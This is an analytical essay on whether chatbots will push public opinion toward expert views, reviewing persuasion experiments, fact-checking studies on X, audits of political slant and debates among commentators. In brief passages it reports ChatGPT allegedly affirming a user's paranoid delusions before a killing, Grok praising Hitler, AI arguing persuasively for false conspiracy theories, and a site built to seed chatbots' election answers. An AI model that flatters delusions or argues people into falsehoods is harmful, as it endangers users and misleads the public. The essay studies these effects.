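Williams suggested to Altay that AI might most help people who argue badly for false beliefs, and Altay pointed to the money and trust that well-meaning institutions have. The experiments make Williams's worry credible, since AI argued persuasively for theories that were overwhelmingly false. They do not show that AI helps false claims more than true ones, because nobody compared the AI's arguments with those that human believers and debunkers would have written.

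Altay's point about money looks weaker than his point about trust. In the 2025 study, a reward model raised the effect of a small open-source LLM from about six points to nine, enough to match a much larger commercial model. A group with modest resources could do the same, and no company's safeguards would stop it. But the group would still have to get people to talk to its chatbot, and a trusted institution has the advantage there.

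Two other findings favour accurate beliefs. When researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them and used a second conversation to correct its false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level, although real propagandists do not correct their claims a few minutes later. Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it dropped by 24 percentage points. After it argued in favour, the proportion rose by at most nine points, and with GPT-5.2 it fell. The posts were only mock-ups, but people may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, so false beliefs that chatbots create may spread less than the private ratings suggest.

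### From the laboratory to the public

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on trials that measure short-term changes in attitude. They read the transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy study and found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive or as a liberal product. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and her co-authors fear that such encounters could strengthen the original belief or make people distrust chatbots in general. They also point out that each conversation is different, so researchers cannot fully control what a trial tests.

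The complaint about short-term measurement is not entirely fair to the 2024 study, which followed people for two months. Because the average includes angry participants, it also shows that resistance did not cancel the overall effect. But averages can hide a minority who became more convinced, and a survey cannot show how people will treat the next chatbot they meet. How long the effect lasts also varies, and in the study of political issues, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

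A bigger problem is that the surveys paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI. In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues also doubted that many entrenched conspiracy believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

A chatbot's effect on an electorate depends heavily on how many people talk to it, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points on a 100-point scale of opinion, 2% of the electorate talks to it, and 40% of the effect lasts until polling day. The average shift across the electorate is 10 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.08 points. If the chatbot reached 30% of the electorate, the shift would be 1.2 points. The 10 points and the 40% are close to what the political experiments found, but the 2% and the 30% are invented, because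 nobody knows how many people would talk to such a chatbot. These are also shifts in opinion, and many people could change their opinion slightly without changing their vote. A rival campaign's chatbot could cancel some of the shift.

Williams's earlier claim that persuasion is very hard therefore still describes what campaigns achieve with adverts and brief contact, but it poorly describes what happens when someone argues with a capable chatbot. In the 2026 debating experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it. The difficulty is mostly in getting people into the conversation, which is a much smaller obstacle for companies whose chatbots people already use than for campaigns that have to find an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

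## His argument that chatbots move opinion toward expert views

Williams's essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" is about general-purpose chatbots, which people consult for their own reasons and which have not been instructed to persuade anyone. He expects them to move public opinion toward expert views just by answering questions. The persuasion experiments are not enough to support this claim, because nearly all the chatbots in them were instructed to change someone's mind.

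### The argument of the 2026 essay

Williams thinks social media shifted influence from experts to ordinary people, and he expects LLMs to partly reverse that. In a passage that the Ukrainian news site Hvylya quotes, he calls them "a kind of anti-social media" because their answers lean heavily toward expert opinion.

The way companies build LLMs partly explains this lean. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, which makes a similar case, notes that major newspapers and academic publishers make up a much larger share of the training data than of the internet. Companies then train the models further to defer to mainstream experts and avoid fringe positions.

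Williams puts more weight on commercial incentives. The columnist Chris Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his argument that AI companies hope to profit by putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". Partisan or false answers would spoil that product and could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Eric Levitz develops the point in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026). A video platform earns as much from a popular flat-earth video as from an equally popular astrophysics lecture, but a law firm will not pay for a model that misstates case law. Levitz thinks it would be hard to build a model that is accurate for lawyers and flattering for everyone else without making it less useful.

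Accurate answers change nothing if people ignore them, as many people ignore human experts. Williams thinks chatbots will do better because they can draw on vast knowledge to answer each person's particular doubts, and they never get tired or frustrated. They are also polite, whereas experts who try to educate the public often seem condescending, which makes agreeing with them feel like a loss of status. Levitz adds that conversations with a chatbot are usually private, which makes it easier to concede. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, evidence accounted for most of the effect, which supports the point about knowledge more than the point about politeness.

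Williams compares this to a proposal the American journalist Walter Lippmann made about a century ago. Lippmann argued that the modern world was too vast for anyone to understand firsthand, and he wanted "intelligence bureaus" in which experts would assemble the facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers. According to Hvylya, Williams thinks Western countries partly followed this plan after the Second World War, as they expanded their civil services and science agencies and journalism became a profession. He thinks commercial chatbots now do the bureaus' work in a form Lippmann could not have imagined. He accepts that the old objections to Lippmann still apply, because experts make mistakes and democracies benefit from disagreement.

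Williams expects chatbots to matter only "at the margin", and says that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would very likely reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the media. He also calls the thesis "highly speculative". Hvylya reports him saying that his main reason for believing it is his own extensive use of LLMs. This is weak evidence about the public, since a philosopher comparing sources probably asks different questions from someone with a grievance.

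### Converging and diverging media

Williams builds on an idea from the journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*. Matthews calls a medium "converging" if it brings people's pictures of reality closer together, and "diverging" if it drives them apart. The printing press was diverging because it spread Protestant ideas and let readers notice more contradictions by comparing texts that no medieval monk could have read side by side. American network television was converging. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts, and with so few competitors a network gained little by being different.

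Matthews groups social media with the printing press and LLMs with network television. A social media feed selects material for each user, while an LLM behaves much the same for everyone until somebody gives it more context. His main example is the killing of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis in January 2026. Elon Musk claimed she had tried to run people over. When users of X, Musk's social media platform, asked Grok, his own company's chatbot, it replied that she had not. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

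Matthews quotes Williams's remark that "social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it", and Williams's essay takes up Matthews's framework. But their ideas differ. A state broadcaster in a dictatorship can lead everyone to share a false picture of reality, so Williams also needs to show that the shared picture follows the experts, which one well-chosen exchange with Grok cannot establish.

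### Fact-checking on X

The largest body of evidence comes from X, where users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The researchers compared the bots' verdicts with each other and, for a sample of 100 posts, with those of human fact-checkers.

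| Comparison | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok on X and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity on X and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, rather than through X, did about as well as a human fact-checker. A newer version of the study had similar results. On its 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time (*Fact-check?*, 2026).

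These results support Williams's claim about expertise more than Matthews's claim about convergence. On 13.6% of the posts that both bots rated, one bot called the post true and the other called it false, so two people who asked different bots about the same post could get opposite answers. Agreement among the humans was also low, so there was often no single expert view for a chatbot to match.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. This supports Williams's argument more directly than the persuasion experiments do, because the chatbots were only checking a claim. However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they were told it came from Grok, though not when they were told it came from Perplexity.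 On X, people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. If each party adopts its own chatbot, people may come to trust or distrust chatbots along party lines, as they now do newspapers.

Both bots nevertheless rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. The commentator Richard Hanania (2026) finds this encouraging, because the Americans who most distrust established institutions are consulting a source that often contradicts their own side. But asking for a fact-check doesn't show that someone has an open mind. *Fact-check?* notes that some people tag a bot only to mock whoever wrote the post, and that the bots' replies often reach small audiences.

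Chatbots may also be displacing Community Notes, the volunteer-written corrections that appear under misleading posts on X. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how the programme would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors and notes written all fell below that estimate. The number of requests to Grok therefore overstates the benefit of its answers.

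### The Financial Times analysis

John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea on wider political opinions in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times column published on 28 March 2026, less than four weeks after Williams's essay. He used tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society, which Language Log traces to the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. He found that Grok nudged people toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them toward the centre-left. On average, all four moved people away from the extremes, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

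James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch used LLMs in place of real people to simulate the users, and told half of them what to believe based on the survey data. He then calculated each simulated user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80% for the starting opinion and 20% for the chatbot's answer. Burn-Murdoch cited the large British study of political persuasion to justify these weights, but the chatbots in that study were trying to persuade people, and its results don't include a general figure of 20%.

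The formula produces much of the convergence by itself. Suppose opinions run from −10 on the far left to 10 on the far right, and a chatbot gives everyone an answer at 2. A user who starts at 10 ends at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4, and one who starts at −10 ends at −7.6. The distance between them shrinks from 20 to 16, and it would shrink by the same amount for any answer the chatbot gave to both users. Burn-Murdoch measured where the answers fall and how much they bend toward the user, and his results suggest that most chatbots do not simply follow a partisan to the extreme. But he assumed that real partisans would move toward the chatbot's answers.

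### Sycophancy and personalisation

A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear would undo the effect Williams expects. This tendency, which developers call sycophancy, can grow over a long series of conversations. Levitz gives the extreme case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who told ChatGPT about his paranoid delusions for months until it began to affirm them. It allegedly nudged him toward killing his mother. Levitz fears that a company losing the competition for business customers might make its chatbot more flattering to hold people's attention.

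Williams replies that these biases are real but that LLMs will still be much more reliable than most of the sources people actually use. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the British blog From Arse to Elbow, quotes this reply. Matthews is less sure, and says dangerous flattery is what gives him most pause. He suspects, though, that it affects a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the prospect of paying huge damages will push companies to reduce it.

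A small audit supports Williams on everyday personalisation. For the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the November midterms. A browser extension asked each person's account the same election questions, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale. Memory moved the answers toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate outright.

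These results are preliminary, but a bias that small is hardly an echo chamber. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, though, so the audit doesn't show how chatbots respond to people who ask leading ones. Williams's own theory, the market for rationalisations, predicts that many people will. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe is much more likely to get expert opinion than someone who asks for the ten best arguments against it. Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study which found that about half of ChatGPT use is asking for information rather than getting writing or other tasks done, but nobody has shown how many of the political questions are sincere inquiry.

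### Owners who steer their models

Musk has already tried to steer a chatbot. In 2025 his company xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The company reversed many of the changes. Hanania concludes that nobody can make an AI that is worth using and also consistently reflects one man's view of politics. He also doubts there is much of a market for a biased chatbot, because people want to believe they are getting the truth.

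One clumsy attempt is a poor basis for the first conclusion. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a much larger test from before that year's Swedish election. Researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, then compared the positions in them with the parties' positions. Five models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. An owner can apparently shift a model on selected subjects without wrecking it.

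Hanania's point about the market also counts partly against his own view. If people want to feel that they are getting the truth, they will avoid an openly partisan chatbot but may use one whose slant they cannot see. Competition gives some protection, since a user who catches Grok in an error can ask Claude, but not where a government decides which chatbots people may use. Levitz counts an authoritarian state that programs the major models among the worst cases.

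### The sources behind the answers

Chatbots depend on journalists and others to find things out, and they may be taking away the income that pays for this work. The Argument cites a Pew Research Center study which found that Google users in March 2025 were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above the results. A later study found that these summaries cut clicks to other sites by 38%. Williams's argument about incentives only partly answers this concern. AI companies need reliable reporting, so they have a reason to pay for it, but each would do even better if a competitor paid.

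The midterms exposed a related weakness. Training data contain nothing about last week's debate in a Senate race, so a chatbot has to search the web, where anyone can post material for it to find. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Ben Werdmuller (2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. A chatbot can cite a site without repeating its slant, and companies can teach their models to choose better sources. But Williams's account works best for questions that experts have studied for years, such as whether vaccines cause autism. On a local election, there may be no expert consensus to pass on, and one person can supply much of what chatbots find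 instead.

### Whether "moderate" is a political position

From Arse to Elbow objects that Burn-Murdoch equates expert views with moderate views. The blogger thinks centrists like chatbots for pushing aside opinions outside a narrow range, some of which may turn out to be right. He also thinks that calling the result "objective reality" hides a political preference.

This objection is weak on questions of fact but strong on questions of value. Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots almost never endorse claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, and rejecting those claims does not make a chatbot centrist. But while experts can estimate what immigration does to wages, their expertise cannot settle how much immigration a country should have. Burn-Murdoch also found that Grok pulled people toward the centre-right while the other models pulled them toward the centre-left, so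 the models cannot all have been following the same expert consensus.

There is also evidence that chatbots favour existing policies. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as existing, and about 34% when the question presented the same trade-off as a new proposal. Changing a policy has its own drawbacks, which might justify some of that gap. Still, a chatbot with this tendency would favour defenders of current policy over reformers, and both might mistake its answer for neutral expertise.

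### When the experts are wrong

Williams recognized the main danger in his argument two years before he made it. In his 2024 essay on disinformation, he quoted Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Like Williams, Alexander expected the establishment to have the better technology, so he thought the biggest threat might be propaganda bots locking in establishment narratives and drowning out dissent. Alexander added that readers unworried about this in the United States should at least worry about it in China, where the government already pays people to post propaganda. In his reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Williams called a victory for establishment propaganda "a genuine danger".

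In 2026 he describes a similar shift of influence toward the establishment, and mostly welcomes it. The two positions are partly compatible. The bots Alexander had in mind would approach people uninvited, and some would pose as friends for months before slipping in a message, whereas people consult a chatbot knowingly and can argue with its answers. But dissent can disappear without deception if enough people ask a few systems that all give the establishment's answer. Williams now treats this as a drawback of the change he hopes for. According to Hvylya, he writes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that LLMs "might reduce epistemic diversity", meaning the range of views and approaches in a society.

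That range helps people find mistakes. When many newspapers and researchers work separately, there is a fair chance that one will notice another's error. The Argument points out that the leading models come from a handful of companies, which use overlapping data and hire from the same few thousand researchers, so their errors are more likely to match. Network television had the same problem. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the American South. A few years later Smith could say the same things on air, because the mood in the country and in news organisations had changed.

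Unlike a 1961 newscast, a chatbot will usually explain a minority view when asked, as a commenter on Language Log observed about climate scepticism. But people have to know that a dissenting view exists before they can ask about it, and they often learn of it from the noisy, unfiltered media that Williams hopes chatbots will partly displace.

How serious this becomes depends on how much chatbots change opinion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, predicts that most people will continue to follow little political news and that AI will mainly reinforce existing habits. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites survey estimates that 8% to 40% of Americans have used AI for information about elections, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates may leave out people who only read the AI summaries in search results. If the low estimates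 are right, chatbots would do little to correct the public's errors or to protect the experts' errors.
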